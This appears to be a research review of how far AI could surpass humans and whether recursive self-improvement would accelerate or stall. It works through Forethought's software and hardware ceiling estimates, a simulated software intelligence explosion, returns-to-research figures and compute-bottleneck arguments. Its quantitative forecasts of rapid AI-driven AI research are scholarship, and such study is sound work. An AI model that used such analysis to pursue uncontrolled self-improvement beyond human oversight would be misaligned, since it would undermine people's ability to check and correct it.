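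METR could not get useful AI evaluations out of models that excel at checkable tasks, which is some evidence for a plateau. Ord adds that even a model with an infinite time horizon could be weak in skills the tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

The reply is that skills can carry over from one task to another. De Neufville doubted that language models could produce insights near the edge of human knowledge until they solved important open problems in mathematics. Their forecasting improved over the same period, including on market questions that need judgement. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, because the best forecasting bots use purpose-built systems to gather and weigh evidence. But the improvement in forecasting is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only at tasks a computer can mark instantly.

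If automatic grading failed, the fault would also lie in the training method. A better method could fix it, and the failure would give no reason to think that human judgement is the best possible.

### What evolution shows

According to the evolutionary argument, intelligence was so valuable to our species that natural selection should have increased it until further gains became very hard to achieve. The human brain already uses about 15 to 20 percent of the body's energy, and a baby's head barely fits through the birth canal. On this view, we stopped getting smarter because the returns to intelligence had fallen steeply.

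But natural selection stops favouring greater intelligence when its drawbacks for an animal outweigh its benefits. That can happen because more intelligence would bring little further benefit or because the drawbacks are large, and only the first would limit AI. The width of the birth canal and the food an animal can gather both limit the size of its brain, but neither limits a data centre.

Suppose each unit of intelligence takes a fixed amount of resources, and machines need a hundredth as much per unit as animals do. Selection stops raising intelligence when the benefit of one more unit no longer exceeds the benefit of using those resources elsewhere. If the benefit of intelligence grows like the logarithm of its level I, machines settle at 100 times the animal level. Going from an animal at 100 to a machine at 10,000 then doubles the total benefit. Suppose instead that the benefit is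 1 − 1/I, which can never exceed 1. If animals settle at 10, machines settle at 100, and the benefit rises only from 0.90 to 0.99.

The second case is close to Chollet's comparison with a ball that is already nearly round. Evolution could have stopped where it did in either case, so we can't use the evolutionary argument to determine which one we are in.

It is doubtful that natural selection had already pushed human intelligence as far as it could. Human language is perhaps 50,000 to 150,000 years old, a short time for evolution to reshape the brain. People also differ a great deal in mathematical and other abilities, although their brains use similar amounts of energy. And evolution favours having descendants over solving problems, so someone who can benefit from a clever neighbour's inventions has less need to spend calories on a more capable brain.

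Smith makes the best point in favour of a nearby limit. Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like any other clever person if he were asked where to have lunch. Perhaps lunch recommendations can't get much better than a clever person's. If so, people may be close to the limit at everyday judgement, which our ancestors needed constantly, but far from it at skills evolution never selected for, such as higher mathematics.

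### How chess can be linear, exponential or S-shaped

In 2018 a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but the programs' Elo ratings had risen almost linearly. If designing better machines is like chess, the post argued, machine intelligence will also grow at little more than a linear rate.

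The shape depends on the scale. For a player who is d rating points ahead, the expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent. Take an invented program that gains 50 points a year and starts 400 points below a human champion whose strength never changes:

| Year | Rating compared with the champion | Strength compared with the champion | Expected score against the champion |
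|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 times | 9% |
| 8 | level | 1 times | 50% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 times | 91% |
| 24 | +800 | 100 times | 99% |

The program's rating rises at a steady rate, while its strength, which sets the odds of winning, grows exponentially. Its expected score against the champion therefore follows an exact logistic curve, which levels off at 100 percent and reaches its midpoint in the year the program matches the champion.

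A test that scores AI by how often it beats a person will flatten soon after AI passes that person, even if AI keeps improving as fast as ever. FrontierMath has a similar limit because a model can't score above 100 percent, and this limit of the test is why Epoch AI has declared the top tier saturated.

CITP's argument still holds in one respect, because each additional 100 rating points required multiplying computing power and algorithmic efficiency again, whatever the scale. The explosion argument depends on how much better a more capable AI is at building its successor, and neither a straight line in Elo nor an exponential in strength shows that.

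Alexander measures chess programs on another scale, the handicap at which a human still has a chance. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have restored the human's advantage. Since then the figure has risen to about 2.4 pawns. Progress toward the third pawn has been a little slower, and one AI model he consulted produced a guess of 3 to 5 pawns for perfect play. By this measure, chess programs may already have covered much of the distance from the best humans to perfect play.

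Narayanan and Kapoor might say that AI should be compared with people who use AI, since they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than such people. In chess, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and argued for years that they were stronger than a computer alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that the human had stopped contributing anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but consider chess unusual because it depends so much on speed. Speed is a poor explanation for AI's success on protein folding and open mathematical problems, since people had decades to work on them.

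### What a general ceiling would require

There is clearly room to outperform human experts at chess, mathematics, predicting protein structures and diagnosing hard cases. There is probably little room in predicting the results of games between evenly matched sports teams, and perhaps in giving everyday advice. In geopolitical forecasting, AI has reached the experts' level, but nobody has measured how much better a forecaster could be. Even less is known about how far experts could be outperformed at persuading people against their interests, choosing research directions or running an organisation.

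Different reasons could apply in different fields. AI might stop near human level in sport because of luck and in writing because no program can grade it. But for AI to level off near human ability in general, all of the following would have to be true:

1. **Most important fields differ from mathematics and diagnosis.** In each one, either the best people are close to what anyone could achieve, or AI has no source of feedback better than human opinion.
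2. **New information doesn't help much.** AI can't run experiments, record skilled workers or build simulations that reveal patterns people have missed. If it can, the limits set by human data move, and so may some errors that look irreducible.
3. **Skills gained where answers are checkable don't spread.** Superhuman ability in mathematics and programming would have to bring little improvement in planning, judgement or scientific creativity.
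4. **AI research itself is near its human limit.** Ceilings that come from human data or automatic grading belong to current methods. An AI that was much better than people at inventing training methods could remove them, so these ceilings last only if AI researchers, human or artificial, can't find a better method.
5. **Only the quality of thought counts.** *From AGI to ASI* considers a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems, because machines can have more memory, run faster and copy themselves exactly. A near-human ceiling on each system would still allow all of that.

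The fourth condition is the hardest to test from outside. It also has the most serious consequences if false, because AI far above human level in a single field would then be enough to raise the limit on AI ability in others.

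## How far above human ability the ceiling lies

If AI gets well past the best humans, something further up will eventually stop it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six possible ceilings, starting with the most distant:

1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that was stacked against it, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
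2. **Intelligence per unit of resources.** The Solar System has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. A mind that drew on the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that drew on a single star, but spreading that far would take a very long time.
3. **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. **The type of algorithm.** Some other design might get far more intelligence out of the same computing power than the best possible neural network.
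5. **Training data.** Existing data leave out a great deal, especially what people can't put into words.
6. **The AI that starts the explosion.** Its own limitations could stop the climb before any of the other ceilings matter.

AI can rise no higher than the lowest ceiling that applies to it, so a system that has run out of useful data may stall even if physics leaves plenty of room. But several of these ceilings can move. A new kind of chip would raise the third, a new kind of algorithm would raise the fourth, and experiments could supply some of the missing data. Ord notes that people discussing self-improvement sometimes assume an explosion would stop only at the first ceiling, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational.

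### The most intelligent machine possible

The top of the scale has a mathematical definition. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a measure of intelligence that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. It scores an agent by its performance on every task that a computer could simulate:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the agent can expect to earn on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, so a task that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much.

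Hutter also defined the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Approximations improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for equal gains.

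AIXI shows that this scale has a top, but we don't know how far below it people are, because nobody can compute a person's score either. The average over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for an AI that has to work in ours, a criticism the DeepMind researchers acknowledge.

Their standard for superintelligence is far more modest than AIXI. As a rough definition, a superintelligent system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do the work about ten times faster.

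Even that system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It couldn't send a signal faster than light. It would have to wait for the results of any experiment it couldn't simulate accurately, such as one on a living organism or an economy. Building things would take time, energy and materials. Its measurements would have limited precision, and some problems would need more computation than anyone could ever do, or have no computable answer.

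Theoretical limits on computation rarely determine what a superintelligence could do in practice. Playing provably perfect chess would require a search too large for any computer, yet programs that search a tiny fraction of the possibilities easily beat every human. Whether a superintelligence could cure ageing depends on whether a good enough shortcut exists, and often the only way to find out is to look for one. The theory therefore shows that there is a ceiling but not how far above human ability it lies, and estimates of that distance have to start from today's AI.

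### The room for better software

The most detailed estimate comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient AI training could become, using the human brain as a halfway point.

By a common estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to take over AI research will need 10^28 operations of training and will then match a human expert while using the same computing power. Its training would be 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) less efficient than a human's. Both numbers are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

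The second step goes beyond the brain, which is unlikely to be the best possible learner. Davidson and Houlden list seven reasons and guess how much each one might be worth:

| Why human learning falls short | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Experts spend little of their time learning their own field | 3 to 10 times |
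| Learning material could be much better | 3 to 300 times |
| Biology restricts the brain's wiring and learning rules | 3 to 100 times |
| Nobody has all the most helpful gene variants | 3 to 10 times |
| Evolution may have missed better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| People coordinate through slow, imprecise language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 7,000, or about four orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high guesses gives about 14 orders, which Davidson and Houlden reduce to ten because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two steps gives an estimate that software is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its limits.

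The first row accounts for up to five of those orders of magnitude, and it rests on a bold comparison between the brain and a language model. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for language models, a model should train on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about a billion pieces of data over 30 years, counting one a second. By that rule, it gets about two million times too little. But the rule describes a particular kind of neural network, and the brain may follow a very different rule. One piece of data a second is also a strange way to count what the eyes and ears take in, and at a thousand a second the shortfall would be only two thousandfold.

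Past gains in training efficiency are another reason for caution. The largest that Davidson and Houlden cite is two orders of magnitude over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. Even the low end of their range is six orders of magnitude.

Forethought's publications give slightly different figures for software. Davidson and colleagues give 13 orders of magnitude in their summary and 12 in the body of their paper, and the underlying calculation supports 12. Forethought's research note on physical limits assumes that the AI needs 10^29 operations of training, which makes the first step 5 orders. The second step adds 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. Davidson and Houlden's midpoint is 11 because they assume a tenth as much training. Both calculations put the ceiling in the same place, but an AI that needs ten times the computing power to reach a given ability starts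 ten times further below the ceiling.

### Better chips, and more of them

Computing hardware has a firmer limit, because one part of it follows from physics. Erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

energy per erased bit = k_B × T × ln 2

T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

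A chip that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps an 8-bit answer loses at least eight bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, so Forethought rounds the figure up to ten. Losing ten bits per operation allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. In early 2025, chips performed about 10^13, which left room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement.

Only about two of those orders of magnitude are within reach of current chip technology, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Forethought uses. The other four would take a type of hardware that nobody yet makes, so Ord's third ceiling is much lower than Landauer's limit. It might also be possible to get past Landauer's limit, because it applies only to operations that erase information, which a "reversible" computer would avoid.

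The number of chips that can run depends on energy. Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025 and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captured at that time. Together, these increases would allow about 300,000 times as many chips of the same kind. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would multiply the energy supply by another billion.

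Since gains in software, chip quality and chip numbers multiply, their orders of magnitude add up:

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | 9 | 32 |

If each tenfold increase in effective compute keeps bringing as much progress as it has in recent years, 12 orders of magnitude would equal roughly four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. These totals describe what physics might permit, and Forethought deliberately leaves out regulation and the rising difficulty of research. The lower rows also depend on slow work such as building chip factories, which takes years, so an explosion that lasted only months would have to rely mostly on software.

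### A simulated software explosion

Davidson and Houlden also simulate how quickly AI would approach the software ceiling if the stock of chips stayed fixed. The simulation starts when AI takes over all AI research, with 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher. Each system is as capable as that researcher and thinks 30 times as fast.

The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. A doubling means any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Each doubling takes a different time from the one before:

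next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(s(1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to research. When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the next doubling is quicker. s measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At the median value of 0.3, doubling their number speeds it up by only 23 percent. After each doubling, the simulation subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

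In the median settings, r is 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude of effective compute away. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has produced half of all AI progress. One year of overall progress, or one order of magnitude, therefore equals eight software doublings, so the ceiling is 88 doublings away.

They estimate that handing the research to AI would make software progress eight times as fast, which cuts the first doubling time from three months to 11.4 days. The first step multiplies this by 2^(−0.05), giving 11.0 days, and r falls from 1.2 to 1.186. Repeating the calculation gives:

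| Doublings so far | Orders of magnitude gained | r | Time for the next doubling | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.13 | 9.8 days | 1.8 months |
| 15 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 4.7 months |
| 28 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 11.2 days | 8.7 months |
| 44 | 5.5 | 0.60 | 43 days | 19 months |
| 49 | 6.1 | 0.53 | 94 days | 29 months |

Progress accelerates until r falls to 1, which happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after about 1.8 orders of magnitude of software improvement and a little under five months. By then software is improving about 10.7 times as fast as it did under human researchers, up from eight times at the start. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from handing the research to AI, and the feedback loop increases the pace by only about a third.

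In this run, the first year brings about 4.4 years' worth of progress at the recent rate, and the second year adds about 1.4. After 29 months, software is improving more slowly than it did when people did the research, although almost half the distance to the ceiling remains. AI does not get close to the ceiling in any useful length of time.

Moving the ceiling therefore makes less difference than one might expect. With the other settings unchanged, a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away gives about 3.4 years of progress in the first year, and one 16 orders away gives about 5.2. The initial speed-up matters more. A twofold speed-up gives about 1.1 years of progress in the first year, and a 32-fold speed-up gives about 6.7.

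The ceiling matters a great deal when returns to research are high, because AI gets close to it. If r starts at 2.4, the first year brings about ten years of progress, nearly enough to reach a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away. But four of those orders of magnitude arrive in about ten days, and training a leading model currently takes months. Davidson and Houlden try a variant in which developers use some of the software gains to shorten training, and their overall results hardly change.

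Those results come from running the simulation many times with settings drawn at random from wide ranges:

| Progress at the recent rate | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden think AI could make 30 years of progress in one year only with about 30 orders of magnitude of software gains or a radically new approach to AI.

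They call the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and tell readers not to trust its exact numbers. They warn of "garbage in, garbage out", especially for the distance to the ceiling. Returns might drop sharply long before the ceiling, or only once AI has almost reached it. The simulation also leaves out pauses for safety checks or legal review. Less capable AI may have made the easiest improvements before the simulation begins, which would make the explosion smaller. A variant with gradual automation still produced a somewhat larger explosion, because it also assumed higher returns and more room to grow.

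One commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* thought these warnings were still too weak. The commenter accepted that crude estimates could be useful but objected to the paper's stated aim of evaluating "exactly how dramatic" the explosion would be. This is a fair criticism of the wording, and the version on Forethought's website no longer has "exactly" in that sentence. It is less damaging to the main result, since a range from a slight speed-up to a decade of progress in a year hardly suggests much precision.

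Erdil and Barnett raise a more serious challenge in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They doubt that software alone could drive an explosion through many orders of magnitude. AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. If one can't easily replace the other, millions of AI researchers will have to wait for the same chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes an elasticity of 1. If thinking and computing power also count equally, a millionfold increase in thinking raises the total research input a thousandfold, and there is no maximum. Erdil and Barnett point to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and equal weights, the formula becomes

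research input = (½ L^(−3/7) + ½ C^(−3/7))^(−7/3)

where L is the amount of thinking and C is the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. If C stays at 1, even infinite L raises the research input only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett say that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved by even one order of magnitude.

A figure from factories is weak evidence about AI laboratories, and Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), caution that it is unclear whether the two inputs are hard to substitute for each other. If Erdil and Barnett are right, though, the explosion would stall ten or more orders of magnitude below the software ceiling, and the ceiling's height would hardly matter until chip production caught up.

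### Turning effective compute into ability

All these distances are in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Inferring from them how far AI could surpass people is the weakest part of the case for a high ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that started with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts would end up with 30 million superintelligent ones. The gap between each of these systems and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. On this conversion, even the lowest estimate of the software ceiling, six orders of magnitude, would meet the capability standard.

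The numbers for copies and speed are fairly easy to interpret, but "three times the gap" is much harder because ability has no agreed unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, shows how much the choice of unit matters. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Epoch AI's data imply that 1 percent more training compute raises capability by about 6.5 percent, if capability is defined as e raised to the power of the index. A tenfold increase in training compute then multiplies capability by about three million, while adding 15 points to the index itself. Both figures are correct, but we can't infer from either what a system with 15 more points can do.

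*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids part of this problem by asking what capability is worth in researchers:

effective researchers = computing power for running AI × capability^γ

The exponent γ converts capability into an equivalent number of workers. If the same index defines capability in both steps, the choice of unit cancels out. The important quantity is γ × 6.5, the percentage rise in effective researchers from 1 percent more effective compute in training. Davidson and Houlden's simulation sets this product at about 2, which would make γ about 0.3. They base the 2 on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The simulation applies the number to minds beyond the human range, which neither source covers.

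The link between computing power and capability also varies between model families. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured it in three generations of Meta's LLaMA models and used the results to estimate how fast software was improving. Software appeared to become four times as efficient each year based on LLaMA 2, where extra computing power helped most, and 20 times as efficient based on LLaMA 3.1, where it helped least. The less extra computing power seems to help, the more of the past progress must have come from better software, so an error in measuring the effect of computing power also distorts the estimate of software progress.

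Some software improvements work better at larger scales, and an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would lose that source of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. With 10^15 operations of training, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 30 times as much training, it was 26 times as efficient, and extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a figure of more than 20,000. Some of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas may therefore be a few old ideas becoming more effective as training runs grew.

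The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Better training data may also explain much of the past progress, and an AI could keep improving data without more chips. The Epoch AI article puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15 percent. Forethought's simulation projects much faster progress, with a gain of 4.4 orders of magnitude in the first year of its median run.

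Some gains in efficiency don't raise the top level of ability. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation lets developers reproduce an existing ability with much less compute, but it doesn't produce a model better than the teacher. Davidson and Houlden's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude are meant to cover only gains that would make AI more capable for the same training compute, so past savings from methods like distillation are poor evidence for that range.

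*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the useful output AI produces on those tasks for each unit of computing power. Within a task, it treats doing brilliant work as equivalent to doing adequate work using little computing power. That seems reasonable for fixing software bugs, where many adequate fixes may be worth as much as a few excellent ones, but wrong for a proof that needs a new idea, because a million adequate attempts may all fail.

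Making AI more efficient also doesn't let it do the tasks it can't yet do. To estimate how fast the share of tasks AI can do grows, the paper combines the growth in time horizons with information on how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. This is better than assuming that effective compute improves every kind of ability equally, but it depends on task length being a good guide to what AI can't yet do.

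Forming new concepts may be where AI finds it hardest to surpass humans. *From AGI to ASI* discusses an "abstraction barrier", the possibility that AI trained on human writing can recombine human ideas but not form fundamentally new ones. The paper describes it as highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, could work out general relativity. This suggests that a vast amount of training may not be enough on its own, though no single person from that period could have worked out the theory either. People reached it through centuries of observation and experiment. If AI has to do the same, the speed of physical experiments will limit how quickly effective compute leads to new understanding.

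We can't tell from past progress how well the conversion into ability would hold during a software explosion. Over the past decade, AI's abilities rose as software improved and the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. A software explosion would have to raise ability through better software alone.

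## Whether self-improvement would stall before the ceiling

AI progress could stall long before it nears a ceiling, because each improvement might take much more work than the last even with plenty left to discover. This differs from saturation, where progress slows near the ceiling because little is left to discover. The two can look alike on a chart, but adding researchers or chips would distinguish them, since this would speed up stalled progress and do little under saturation.

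If self-improvement stalled, the height of the ceiling would also hardly matter for years. In the median run of Forethought's simulation, progress fell below its earlier, human-driven pace while almost half the distance to the ceiling remained.

### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he rejects the idea that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

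Thorstad's main reason is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first and the wait between catches grows. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that having an AI do the research wouldn't help for long, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

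He is probably right that AI research will get harder, but that alone doesn't stop self-improvement, because it also enlarges the research workforce. In his example of computer chips, the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, chip progress would have sped up even as ideas got harder to find.

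Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, report similar figures for chips, between five and seven. They warn that these may be somewhat too high, and that much of the extra money went to more expensive experiments, which AI researchers couldn't replace with thinking alone.

Thorstad's other main worry is bottlenecks. If a program's parts run one after another and nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous, the whole program runs only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. AI research likewise depends on mining, power supply and factory construction, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. But even if a bottleneck limited research to ten times its old speed, a decade of research would still fit in a year.

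He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as the chess example showed.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that diminishing returns threaten an improvement of many orders of magnitude, because even a small loss of productivity compounds over many rounds. He accepts that they may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. How far AI could get before diminishing returns stall it depends on how fast research gets harder relative to how fast the AI workforce grows.

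### Returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles.

Suppose AI has taken over the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of software takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next doubling of software requires 1/0.7, or 1.43, doublings of the research total. This makes each doubling of software 2.69 times as much work as the one before. There are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 2.69/2, or 1.35, times as long. If r is 1.4, each doubling is only 1.64 times as much work and takes 0.82 times as long. In general:

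next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

| Total improvement in software | Time if r = 0.7 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 10 months | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 years | 10 months | 4.8 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 91 years | 20 months | 5.5 months |

None of the cases in this table includes a ceiling. With r at 0.7, software never stops improving, but a millionfold gain takes a lifetime. With r at 1.4, the formula reaches infinity after about five and a half months. In practice, something the formula leaves out, such as generation time, would therefore limit the pace well before then.

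The formula also leaves out the effort that researchers waste when many work in parallel. Allowing for this waste moves the values in both outer columns towards those in the middle one.

Self-improvement that eventually stalls can still begin with rapid progress. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software then doubles 30 times in the first year, which they count as about five years of progress at the 2025 rate. The second year brings about a year and a half of progress, and the third about one. So the starting speed can affect first-year progress as much as r does, but r determines whether the rapid progress lasts.

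### Estimates close to one

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's estimates for several fields:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best way to use limited resources
- 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4
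- 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, which uses the same basic approach as today's leading AI. The figures leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and they don't fully count new abilities. Each omission might double r, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing rapidly, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that people don't step in to prevent it.

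Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from the efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Double it, because efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after training, such as better tools and prompts | 4 |
| Stop the growth of computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
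| Allow for discoveries that people will have used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The starting figure is an estimate from data, but the later steps are mostly judgement. For example, the doubling in the second row is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 and 2.5. If Davidson and Houlden had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, r would have been 1.02. With 2.5, it would have been 1.5.

Their full range is 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both loops that stall almost at once and loops that accelerate for a long way. The median of 1.2 is a reasonable best guess, but it is weak evidence about whether the true value is above or below one.

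### Tadepalli's two conditions

Because r represents research as a single quantity, it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

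*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do a share of them, α, and people have to do the rest. AI progress raises both this share (capability) and the amount of work each chip does on the automated tasks (efficiency). The stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

Suppose AI becomes ever cheaper to run but can't take on new tasks. The tasks that only people can do then hold everything up. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can reach at most

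research without AI × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, research can grow at most about sixfold when AI does half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it does 90 percent. If σ were 0, no task could make up for any other, and the limit at 90 percent would be tenfold, as in Thorstad's example of the program.

Now suppose AI keeps taking on new tasks, but running it takes as much compute as before. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so they do less on each one. The number of automated researchers never grows, and research slows as ideas get harder to find.

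A lasting acceleration therefore requires two conditions:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance, and finds that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year. Research staff at leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year, so the returns are 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of staff.

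Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests to calculate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Combining these figures gives capability returns of 3.45.

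He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges:

| Condition | Point estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is the share of draws that produced an explosion, not the probability of one. The draws came from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the capability figure further but wouldn't directly change the efficiency figure.

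The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. The four estimates he pools also differ widely. Dividing each by the growth in research staff gives efficiency returns of about 1.4 from the falling price of running models, 1.2 from the training of language models, 1.1 from image recognition, and 0.1 from a study that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training.

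That last figure would mean a rapid stall. It deserves some weight, because a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep gaining from ever larger training runs. But the study covers training between 2012 and 2023, while Tadepalli's condition concerns the cost of running AI, which falling prices measure more directly. The price data cover a small set of models over about a year and a half.

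The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Computing power for experiments.** All the chips in the model run AI researchers, and testing ideas takes none of them.
- **Superhuman judgement.** An AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions counts only as a more efficient worker on that task.
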